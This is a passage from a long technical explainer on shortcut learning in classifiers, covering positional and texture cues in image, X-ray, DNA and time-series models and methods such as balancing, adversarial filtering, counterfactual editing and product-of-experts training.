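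Randomly shifting the 108-letter sequences during training, as in the enhancer study, would probably have made this classifier worse, because it would have taught the network to treat CGTG next to the adapter the same as CGTG further away. Including the adapters in the input would avoid this problem, because the shifted input would still show how far the motif is from the adapter.

The positional rule depends on the adapter. The networks reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on new sequences copied in another laboratory under the same conditions, but usually did poorly on published datasets made with other adapters or enzymes. CGTG near the start is harmful because it matches this particular adapter. When the researchers used a different adapter, they produced the same effect by inserting motifs that matched the new one. A classifier that has learned only "CGTG near the start" would therefore look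 in the right place but for the wrong motif.

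## Do image and time-series classifiers use the same kinds of cue?

A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence. It cuts the image into small squares called patches and treats them as tokens, usually with position encodings. A convolutional network instead slides small filters over the image.

### Position from the edges of an image

*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that many convolutional networks can detect location from effects at the image's borders. Geirhos and colleagues assumed that a convolutional network could not use position to classify their stars and moons, because its filters are the same everywhere.

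A filter at the border of an image extends past the last pixel, so networks usually surround the image with zeros, known as padding. Suppose an image is a row of five pixels, one of them bright, and a filter replaces each pixel's value with that of its right-hand neighbour. The network then keeps only the highest value, which should discard the bright pixel's location.

| Bright pixel | Input | Output | Highest value |
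|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |

The response to the left-hand pixel would fall one step outside the image, where the network computes no output. A "full" convolution adds enough zeros around the image to compute outputs there too, so the highest value is 1 in both cases.

Kayhan and van Gemert tested this with images of a red and a green block on a black background. The class depended on which block was further left, but in training, one class always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. They swapped these heights in a shifted test set.

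| Treatment of borders | Same heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100% | 0.2% |
| Usual padding with zeros | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Padding with pixels from the opposite edge | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The networks that could detect height did best on the ordinary test and far worse than chance on the swapped one. The effect also extends far from the border. A ResNet-18 could distinguish two locations even with an extra 128-pixel border around the image, and no point in a standard 224-by-224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

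In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether networks trained to classify ordinary photos encode position. They froze each network and trained one small layer to predict every pixel's horizontal position from the network's features. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the layer received only the image. On black images the correlations were 0.75 and 0.99, so the position information could not have come from the content. Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered its correlation on photos to 0.38.

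A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concluded that networks without padding do not encode position. This is compatible with the first row of the table above, although the two seem to conflict, because the experiments measure different things. Without padding, the value at each place depends only on the pixels around it, so it does not indicate the location. But the filters pass over a pixel near the border fewer times than over a central one, so the highest value in the whole image can still depend on where an object was.

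### A white square for each class

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared how readily different architectures learn a positional shortcut. They pasted a white 4-by-4-pixel square into the training images, in a different place for each class, so that its location revealed the label. For another shortcut, they changed the brightness of one region according to the class. An earlier version of the study, by Suhail and Sethi (2025) under the same title, lists the four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photos of animals and vehicles).

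The classifiers had nearly perfect accuracy on every dataset when the test images contained the same squares. Accuracy fell sharply on images without squares, most for vision transformers with position encodings, less for fully connected networks, and least for convolutional networks. Transformers without position encodings came close to the convolutional networks.

The paper's abstract contradicts these results, stating that transformers without position encodings ignored image content the most. The results are more plausible because only the location of the square differed between classes, and a transformer without position encodings treats the patches as an unordered set.

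The ranking of architectures is harder to interpret, because a fall in accuracy between the two test sets does not show how well each architecture would have learned the same images without squares. Vision transformers usually need more data than convolutional networks, so on these small datasets image content may have been a harder cue for them to learn. Convolutional networks might lose their advantage on larger datasets.

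All the architectures relied more on the squares when the learning rate was high, which makes training take larger steps. But longer training also increased this reliance, so a low learning rate may partly have delayed the shortcut instead of preventing it.

Suhail and colleagues also trained a generator to reconstruct what each classifier had learned. The images reconstructed from convolutional networks kept some features of the real images, while those from transformers consisted almost entirely of the shortcut patterns.

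They did not test misleading squares, such as an image of a 3 with the square where a 7 would have it. Sikaroudi, Hosseini and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology*, ran a similar test on tissue images. They printed the label in the corner of every training image, 1 for tumour and 0 for healthy. Without the digit, the classifier's accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. When they printed the wrong digit on one tumour image and one healthy image, the classifier followed the digit both times. Two images are a small sample, but together with the 50% accuracy they suggest that the network had learned almost nothing about the tissue.

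### Texture and shape

In images, texture is a counterpart of composition because it consists of small patterns that recur regardless of the overall arrangement. In an experiment published in 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed convolutional networks and people images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks mostly classified the images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape.

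Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that interpretation. The altered images had texture across the background as well as on the object, which strengthened the texture cue. The textures also contained colours and fragments of outlines. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

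Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting photos into 9 or 36 squares and shuffling them, much as one shuffles DNA while preserving short strings. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photos.

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Less texture | No colour |
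|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ConvNeXtV2 is a convolutional network from 2023. CLIP, a 2021 model trained to match images with captions, came closest to people. The two ResNet50 rows use the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from training.

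The conclusion that networks rely mainly on local shape is less certain than the table suggests, because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left only 18% of the shape. A stronger smoothing filter might have made texture look more important.

The results for 9 squares show that the overall arrangement of an object matters little for these photos. Even the basic ResNet50 kept 83% of its accuracy, so it could recognise most objects from large, unordered pieces. People could too, so this is not necessarily a shortcut.

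### Background and object

A photo's background can also predict its label, as in *Waterbirds*, described earlier, where researchers created the correlation deliberately. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) focuses on cues found outside such contrived tasks, which may be relevant to the answer but are not reliable enough to determine it.

It is hard to measure how much recent models depend on backgrounds. The usual evidence is a fall in accuracy on photos with unusual backgrounds, but *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a study of 18 versions of CLIP, found that in most of the failures, the model confused similar classes. If a model mistakes one species of gull for another on an unusual background, its accuracy falls even though the background did not suggest the wrong species.

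Newer models that answer questions about images may also be misled by backgrounds. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that they can report an object that is not in the picture because that object usually appears against the same background.

### Hospitals in chest X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals. The study used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore gave an AUROC of 0.861.

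A convolutional network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Within each hospital, it did little or no better than a network trained on that hospital alone, scoring 0.805 against 0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 against 0.750 for the NIH. Its high combined score therefore depended largely on telling the two hospitals apart.

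Zech and colleagues tested this directly by selecting training and test sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

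The networks did better on the hospitals they were trained on when the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, but training on the balanced data gave the best result on the Indiana set. This is the pattern a hospital shortcut would produce, although each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.09 because the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. On average, 73% of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence, so covering up the metal tokens would not have solved the problem. Differences in scanners or image processing may have left traces throughout the images.

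COVID-19 datasets had a more extreme version of the flaw. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) point out that many researchers took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. This is the same mistake as choosing unsuitable negatives for a DNA classifier. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on such data, the networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals.

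They then swapped the markers showing the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative image. This shifted the predictions towards the class in which each marker was more common, and the shift was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. They also warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut. For example, differences in how patients were positioned appeared in both of their datasets, so a network could use them and still score well on the second dataset.

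Careful data collection can remove at least some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data alone may not be enough and that the problem is not limited to particular architectures.

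### One point in a time series

A time series is a list of measurements, such as heart monitor readings. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, tested whether a single value could mislead a classifier. They added a spike to the first point of every positive training example, left the negatives and the test data unchanged, and trained a ResNet18. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. A classifier that relied only on the spike would label every test example negative, for an accuracy of about 50% if the classes are the same size.

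The spike clearly affected results on 24 of the 40 datasets tested, but it is only partly a positional cue. In the white-square experiment, every class had a square and only its location differed. Here only the positives had a spike, so a network could have learned to detect a spike anywhere in the series. Moving the spike in the test data would have shown whether the network relied on its position.

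Their detector needs only the trained model and its training data. For each time point $t$, it computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the value $x_{it}$ in example $i$, which measures how much a small change in that value would change the error. It averages this over the $n_c$ examples of class $c$ and ignores the sign of the result:

$$\delta_{t,c} = \left|\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{it}}\right|.$$

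Averaging first lets gradients in opposite directions cancel out, whereas a shortcut tends to push in the same direction in every example. The score is the largest average as a share of the total:

$$\text{SAG}(c) = \frac{\max_t \delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t \delta_{t,c}}.$$

If a series had four points with averages of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the score would be 0.6. The detector reports a shortcut if any class's score exceeds 0.15. The score for the positive class in GunPoint rose from 0.036 to 0.218 after the researchers added the spike.

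The detector found the altered class in 19 of the 24 affected datasets and raised no false alarms on the original data. It also flagged the unaltered class in four of the altered datasets. The highest score on the original data was 0.146, just below the threshold of 0.15. It came from a dataset with only 24 time points, and short series naturally have higher scores. With six points or fewer, the score could never be below 0.15, so a fixed threshold cannot suit every length.

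A high score shows only that the model's sensitivity is concentrated at one moment. That moment may still be relevant, because a real signal that always occurs at the same time could also raise the score. A compositional cue, such as a higher average value, would probably go undetected because its gradient would be spread over the whole series.

### What depends on the kind of data

Whether colour or texture is a shortcut depends on what the images show. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests with ResNet50 classifiers for medical and satellite images. Compared with classifiers of ordinary photos, the medical ones depended more on colour and the satellite ones more on texture. This makes sense because colour can help a doctor recognise disease, and fields and residential areas differ in their surface patterns. But Sikaroudi and colleagues note that the colours of stained tissue also vary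 between hospitals, so colour can reflect both disease and an artefact, as GC content can in DNA.

The effect of position in the training data also seems to differ between text and images. In the text-retrieval experiment, models favoured the part of the document where their training data had put the answers. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, did not find this pattern in the image encoder of a CLIP model. They divided images into seven segments, kept one segment at a time and moved it to each of the seven positions. The middle of an image was the most informative part, but for five of the seven segments, the model matched images to captions best when the segment was at the beginning or end.

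In the text half, the beginning of a caption was the most informative part, and the model was biased towards it. Training on captions with their sentences in random order reduced this bias but did not remove it. After this training, moving a caption's first segment to the end lowered retrieval accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 30 after ordinary training.

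## Does changing the training data remove the shortcut?

A classifier gains nothing from a cue in training if the label is statistically independent of it. If $y$ is the label and $c$ is the value of the cue, the training data should satisfy

$$P(y \mid c) = P(y) \quad \text{for every } c.$$

This is the same as requiring the cue to have the same distribution in every class. A classifier that used only the cue could then do no better than always predicting the most common label.

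Matching class averages is not enough to remove the shortcut. Suppose half the positives have a GC content of 40% and half have 60%, while every negative has 50%. Both classes average 50%, but the rule "negative if GC content is 50%, otherwise positive" classifies every sequence correctly. If the classes are equally large, even a single threshold that labels sequences above 55% as positive classifies three quarters of them correctly.

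### Balancing

The most direct method is to discard or select examples until the cue has the same distribution in each class. For DNA, this usually means selecting negatives that match the positives on the cue. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants* used the program BiasAway to find negatives with the same GC distribution as the positives, then removed any that overlapped known open chromatin.

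Partial matching can leave a usable cue. In one task from robson and Ioannidis's benchmark, *GUANinE v1.0*, models predict how widely a DNA sequence is accessible across cell types, on a scale from 0 to 4. The sequences scored 0 are "partially GC-balanced" negatives from elsewhere in the genome, yet GC content alone has a rank correlation of 0.21 with the score. Incomplete matching may not be the only reason, because GC content also has a correlation of 0.13 with the score in a second task without such negatives.

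Balancing the training data greatly reduced position bias in the retrieval experiment, and in a study by Zech and colleagues, equalising pneumonia rates between two hospitals improved detection at a third. Its main drawback is that it discards data. If 900 of 1,000 positives but only 100 of 1,000 negatives are GC-rich, keeping equal numbers of all four combinations of label and GC content leaves 400 of the 2,000 examples. *When More is Less* (2023) found that balancing disease rates between hospitals often, but not always, improved worst-group performance. The benefit was more consistent when the balanced and unbalanced training sets were the same size, so lost data explains some of the failures.

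Balancing one cue can create another. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, show that balancing often fails to remove only the unwanted dependency and can interfere with regularisation. For example, suppose half of the positives are long, whatever their GC content, while 90% of GC-rich negatives and 40% of GC-poor negatives are long. If 20% of the negatives are GC-rich, half of all negatives are long, so length does not predict the label. If GC content is then balanced so that half of the negatives are GC-rich, 65% of the negatives are long, and length becomes a cue.

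*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much discards meaningful signal. For instance, "not" and "good" could each appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, while "not good" still appeared mostly in negative ones. If every combination of words were balanced, nothing in the text would predict the label.

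### Adding negatives that fool the model

Researchers can use a classifier's mistakes to find missing negatives, without deciding in advance which cue to balance. Umarov, Li and colleagues (2021) did this for human promoters and enhancers in *ReFeaFi*. One network scanned the genome in steps of 50 letters, and a second examined the regions that the first had selected. When the second network predicted a regulatory element where none was on record, the researchers added that sequence to the negatives and trained again, repeating the process several times. With random negatives, the model had mostly used GC content, but GC-rich sequences among the new negatives made that rule unreliable.

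The final ReFeaFi model was tested on chromosome 1, which had been left out of training, with each program's threshold set so that it found half of the known sites. ReFeaFi made 0.93 false predictions for each correct one, compared with 4.0 for EP3, an older promoter program, and 13.5 for Basset, a convolutional network retrained on the same positive examples. The programs also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hard negatives.

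The main risk is that some hard negatives are really positives, and training the model to reject them would teach it the wrong rule. Umarov and colleagues tested 20 unrecorded predictions in cells, and all 20 activated a gene more strongly than the controls did. However, the controls were an empty DNA carrier and random sequences, not ordinary genomic DNA that the model had rejected, so the experiment does not show how many hard negatives had the wrong label.

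Umarov and colleagues also warn against making negatives by editing DNA, because they found that a network very easily detects replaced, inserted or mirrored stretches and learns to recognise the editing instead of the promoters. The random negatives of González and colleagues failed for the same reason. Umarov and colleagues instead moved each hard negative a random distance along the real genome in every round of training, to keep the network from memorising it.

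### Filtering out easy examples

AFLite, a filtering algorithm from *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), also needs no list of cues. It first turns each example into a vector, using a network trained on a small part of the data. It then trains many linear classifiers on random subsets of the remaining examples. An example's *predictability score* is the share of classifiers not trained on it that label it correctly. The algorithm removes the examples with the highest scores and repeats the process until too few predictable ones remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

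This reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the smaller set and tested it on the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent for the three versions of the word-overlap rule.

| Training data | Any sentence made of the premise's words | Unbroken run of words | Complete phrase or clause |
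|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The full dataset contains every example in the filtered one, so the extra examples made the model worse at this test. But filtering did not remove the shortcut, since two of the three scores are still below the 50% expected from guessing. On most of the other tests of inference, the filtered and full datasets gave similar results.

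A stricter filter left 92,000 examples. RoBERTa's accuracy was 62.6% on filtered test data, compared with 92.6% on the original SNLI. Much of this drop is built into the method, because the filter removes the examples that are easy for classifiers using RoBERTa's own features. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are genuinely easy. A hypothesis-only model still scored 48.5%, so some of the telltale words remained.

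For images, losing data hurt more than filtering helped. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusual photos, a network trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full dataset.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) compared AFLite with a filter aimed at six named surface cues in TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models give true answers. With 476 pairs of answers left, a classifier using surface cues separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after the targeted filter. The comparison is biased towards the targeted filter, because the classifier used the same cues that the filter had removed. AFLite should do better on cues that nobody has named, but this comparison did not test those.

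### Editing examples to change their label

Counterfactual editing adds data rather than discarding it, as balancing and filtering do. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Any word that a worker leaves unchanged then appears once with each label. In the original reviews, "romantic" predicted a positive label and "horror" a negative one, but neither word predicted the label in the combined data.

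The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT and for a Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original test | Bi-LSTM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

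The number of edits matters because independence requires every original review to have a revised counterpart. A Bi-LSTM trained on 19,000 originals plus the 1,700 revised reviews scored 79.5% on revised reviews, compared with 92.0% when the training data had equal numbers of each. Each revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents, so editing all of a large dataset is expensive.

Editing also leaves traces, and BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Knowing that a review was revised does not reveal its label, because both groups contain positive and negative reviews, but a classifier could learn the editors' habits, such as putting "thriller-drama" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. The same habits appear in the revised test set, so tests on other sources are better evidence. Training on the mixed data instead of 3,400 originals raised BERT's accuracy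 from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers revise premises and hypotheses from SNLI. A hypothesis-only network trained on the revised pairs scored 34.2% on similar pairs, no better than always choosing the most common label, so the editing had removed the cue. Training BERT on a mix of original and revised pairs raised its accuracy on revised pairs but lowered it on SNLI. BERT scored 77.8% on SNLI and 55.4% on revised pairs when trained on 8,300 original pairs, and 73.5% and 67.1% when trained on the same number of mixed pairs.

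*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that minimal edits produce simplistic changes. It used a language model to make looser rewrites, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than manual edits did. Language models also reduce the cost of editing, but *SALAD* (2025), which uses them for this reason, notes that many such methods still need people or additional models to check the results.

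An image generator can realistically alter a picture until a classifier changes its answer. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that training on such pictures raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 12% over ordinary training. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds feedback from a teacher. This method outperformed other corrections on five datasets without the misleading cue being specified in advance, although the teacher presumably has to recognise a misleading change when it appears.

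Examples can also be edited after training. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to rewrite each test example with different values of the cue, then takes a weighted average of the classifier's predictions. The best version of this method came close to the performance of models fine-tuned on balanced data. The method avoids retraining, but someone has to know which cue to change, and the right weights depend on the training data, so estimating them requires further assumptions.

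### Random changes to DNA

DNA is harder to edit by hand, because nobody can tell by reading it which letters determine its function. *EvoAug* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2023) instead changes sequences at random during training and keeps the original label. The table shows five of its operations applied to the first positive example in the toy dataset.

| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| None | GCCAGATACGGC |
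| Mutation: replace random letters | GTCAGATACAGC |
| Translocation: cut in two and swap the parts | AGATACGGCGCC |
| Insertion: add random letters | GCTTACAGATACGGC |
| Deletion: remove a stretch and pad the ends with random letters | TGAGATACGGCA |
| Inversion: replace a stretch with the opposite strand's sequence | GCCAGATAGCCG |

When a batch includes insertions, the program pads the other sequences to the same length. The changes apply to both positives and negatives, so a network cannot infer the label from them, as it could in Umarov and colleagues' example.

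All five examples still contain GATA, but a random change can destroy the motif. If the translocation cut the motif in the middle, the result would be TACGGCGCCAGA, which has no GATA but would still be labeled positive. Lee, Tang and colleagues expect most motifs to survive.

A more systematic problem is that each operation trains the network to ignore something. Insertions and deletions train it to ignore the distance between motifs, translocations train it to ignore their order, and inversions train it to ignore their strand. Ignoring distance would be wrong for a bacterial promoter, whose two boxes must be the right distance apart. Mutations also train the network to treat single letters as unimportant. Lee, Tang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the network on unaltered sequences in a second stage of training, so that it can unlearn any of these assumptions that are wrong for the real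 data.

The clearest evidence for this second stage, fine-tuning, comes from a test in which networks predicted how single-letter DNA changes affect 15 regulatory elements. Networks trained with random mutations or numerical noise did poorly at first, but after fine-tuning they did better than networks trained normally. Fine-tuning made no significant difference for predicting where proteins bind, perhaps because the rules for those proteins are simple.

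EvoAug improved average performance on all three kinds of task: predicting open chromatin in 161 human cell types and tissues, enhancer activity in fruit fly cells, and protein binding in nine ChIP-seq datasets. Combining several operations worked best, and the gains on the protein-binding task were larger with less data. The first-layer filters also resembled known motifs more closely. The researchers left inversions out of the combinations because inversions helped most when they covered the whole sequence, which amounts to reading the opposite strand.

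Most of the tests used held-out data from the same source as the training data, so these gains do not show that EvoAug removes shortcuts. Translocations move a signal around, as shifted windows do, so they should weaken positional cues. Compositional cues mostly remain, because translocations and inversions leave GC content unchanged, and mutating 10% of the letters in the toy dataset would move the average GC content of the two classes only from 65% and 27% to about 63% and 30%. Fine-tuning on the unaltered data could also bring back a positional shortcut, since those data still contain the cue.

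### Which mutations break the label?

*Assessing the reliability of point mutation as data augmentation for deep learning* (Lee, Ozbulak and colleagues, 2024) compared kinds of mutation. Each codon, a group of three letters in a gene, specifies either one building block of a protein or a stop signal. A silent mutation leaves the building block unchanged, a missense mutation swaps it for another, and a nonsense mutation replaces it with a stop signal.

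The researchers put one to ten mutations of one kind into each training sequence and trained convolutional networks on two tasks, locating splice sites and locating where the translation of a gene into protein starts. The table gives the best of six runs, in percent. For start sites, the measure is the false-positive rate at 80% recall, so lower is better. For splice sites in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant, the measure is precision at 95% recall, so higher is better.

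| Mutations | Start sites: 1 | 10 | Splice sites: 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 2.3 | 2.5 | 95.3 | 96.2 | 94.5 |
| Missense | 2.5 | 2.3 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 95.7 |
| Nonsense | 3.0 | 5.8 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 94.5 |

Without mutations, the figures were 2.5 and 96.1. Nonsense mutations clearly made start sites harder to detect, probably because a real start is not usually followed by an early stop, so the mutations removed part of the core feature while leaving the label unchanged. Missense mutations were more useful than silent ones, although they change the protein.

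Lee, Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that up to three silent or missense mutations generally help and that more usually do harm. Many of the gains are small, and reporting the best run exaggerates them. The results for mutations outside coding regions are unclear, since Lee and colleagues call these mutations generally harmful but also report significant improvements on several datasets. The method requires knowing where each codon begins, because otherwise every mutation is effectively random.

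### Sequences from related species

Duncan, Mitchell and Moses (2024), in *Improving the performance of supervised deep learning for regulatory genomics*, replaced each training sequence with its counterpart from a randomly chosen related species and kept the label. Mutations that destroy an important function tend to disappear during evolution, so these counterparts should preserve motifs better than random changes do. They then fine-tuned on the original sequences, as in EvoAug.

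| Task | Measure | Without relatives | With relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly enhancers, developmental | correlation | 0.661 | 0.689 |
| Fruit fly enhancers, housekeeping | correlation | 0.741 | 0.779 |
| Human open chromatin | AUPRC | 0.536 | 0.575 |
| Yeast protein binding | AUPRC | 0.104 | 0.448 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is higher when a classifier finds more of the positives with fewer false alarms. The largest gain was on the yeast task, which has only 198 positives. To check what the network had learned on this task, Duncan and colleagues inserted the protein's known motif into 1,000 random sequences. Only the network trained with relatives responded to the motif. This is better evidence than the higher AUPRC that the network used the core feature.

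Distant relatives are less useful because their sequences may have lost the function. For developmental enhancers, performance declined beyond the ten closest species, and Duncan and colleagues recommend starting with about ten. Close relatives probably have similar GC content, so this method may leave compositional cues in place too.

Training on many more species can also help. Qiu, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary transfer learning enables organism-wide inference of mammalian enhancer landscapes*, first trained a model on mouse data alone. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with measurements on held-out regions. But across the whole mouse genome, it greatly overestimated activity in many tandem repeats, where a short string occurs over and over. They suspect that the repeats contain strings resembling motifs. The held-out regions did not reveal this error because, like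 the training regions, they came from a preselected set of accessible DNA.

A second model, trained on regions regrouped by how well evolution had preserved them, corrected the error but did not generalise to other species. The training data for the final model, STEAM, also included matching enhancers from up to 241 mammalian genomes, which made it up to 195 times larger. STEAM generalised much better across mammals, even though the added sequences had less reliable labels.

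## Can a model be trained to ignore a known cue?

Researchers who know which cue a classifier is likely to use can change the loss instead of the training data. One approach gives the cue to a second, deliberately limited model during training, so that learning the cue does little to reduce the main model's loss. Another penalises the main model when a separate network can predict the cue from the main model's internal vectors.

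### Answers in the first sentence

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and every answer is a stretch of the passage. A model marks the first and last word of the answer, so each word position is in effect a class. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) selected the 28,263 training questions whose answers lie in the first sentence of the passage. They trained three models on these questions and tested them on ordinary ones, about a third of which are also answered there. The table gives F1, which here measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

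| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, same number | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Answers in the first sentence only | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| The same, later sentences deleted | 63.2 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| The same, sentences shuffled | 65.2 | 81.9 | 86.2 |

BiDAF is a recurrent network. XLNet is a transformer with relative position encodings, and these encodings reduced the loss only slightly. BERT scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was elsewhere.

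The last two rows help explain the failure. BERT trained on single sentences had never seen an answer late in a passage, yet it found such answers in full-length test passages. The main problem was therefore that BERT had learned from full passages to reject everything after the first sentence, not that later positions were unfamiliar. Shuffling the sentences, which keeps the later ones but breaks the link between position and answer, worked about as well as training on single sentences. Neither change is a general remedy, because some questions can only be answered by connecting several sentences in order.

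### The product of experts

Let $p_i$ be the main model's probability for answer $i$, and $b_i$ the probability from a *bias model*, which predicts the answer from the cue alone. A product of experts multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{p_i\,b_i}{\sum_k p_k\,b_k}.$$

This is the same as adding the log-probabilities and applying softmax. During training, the loss depends on $\hat{p}$. At test time, the researchers drop the bias model and use $p$ alone.

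Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, derive the formula from Bayes' rule. Split the input into the cue $x_b$ and everything else, $x_r$, and assume that the two are independent once the label $y$ is known. Then

$$p(y \mid x_r, x_b) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x_r)\,p(x_b \mid y) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x_r)\,\frac{p(y \mid x_b)}{p(y)}.$$

If all labels are equally common, $p(y)$ makes no difference. The bias model supplies $p(y \mid x_b)$, so the main model only has to estimate $p(y \mid x_r)$, the prediction without the cue.

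Suppose there are two possible answers, the main model is undecided, and the bias model gives one answer a probability of 0.9. The combined probability of that answer is then also 0.9. The gradient for the main model's score of the correct answer has size $1 - \hat{p}_y$, which is 0.1 if the bias model's preferred answer is right and 0.9 if it is wrong. Without the bias model, it would be 0.5 either way. The last column below assumes that the cue is right 90% of the time.

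| Bias model | Main model's probability for the cue's answer | Signal if the cue is right | Signal if it is wrong | Average push towards the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.40 |
| present | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| present | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.09 |

With the bias model present, training produces no net increase in reliance on the cue if the main model favours no class, and it reduces that reliance if the main model already uses the cue.

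### Why the weight on the bias matters

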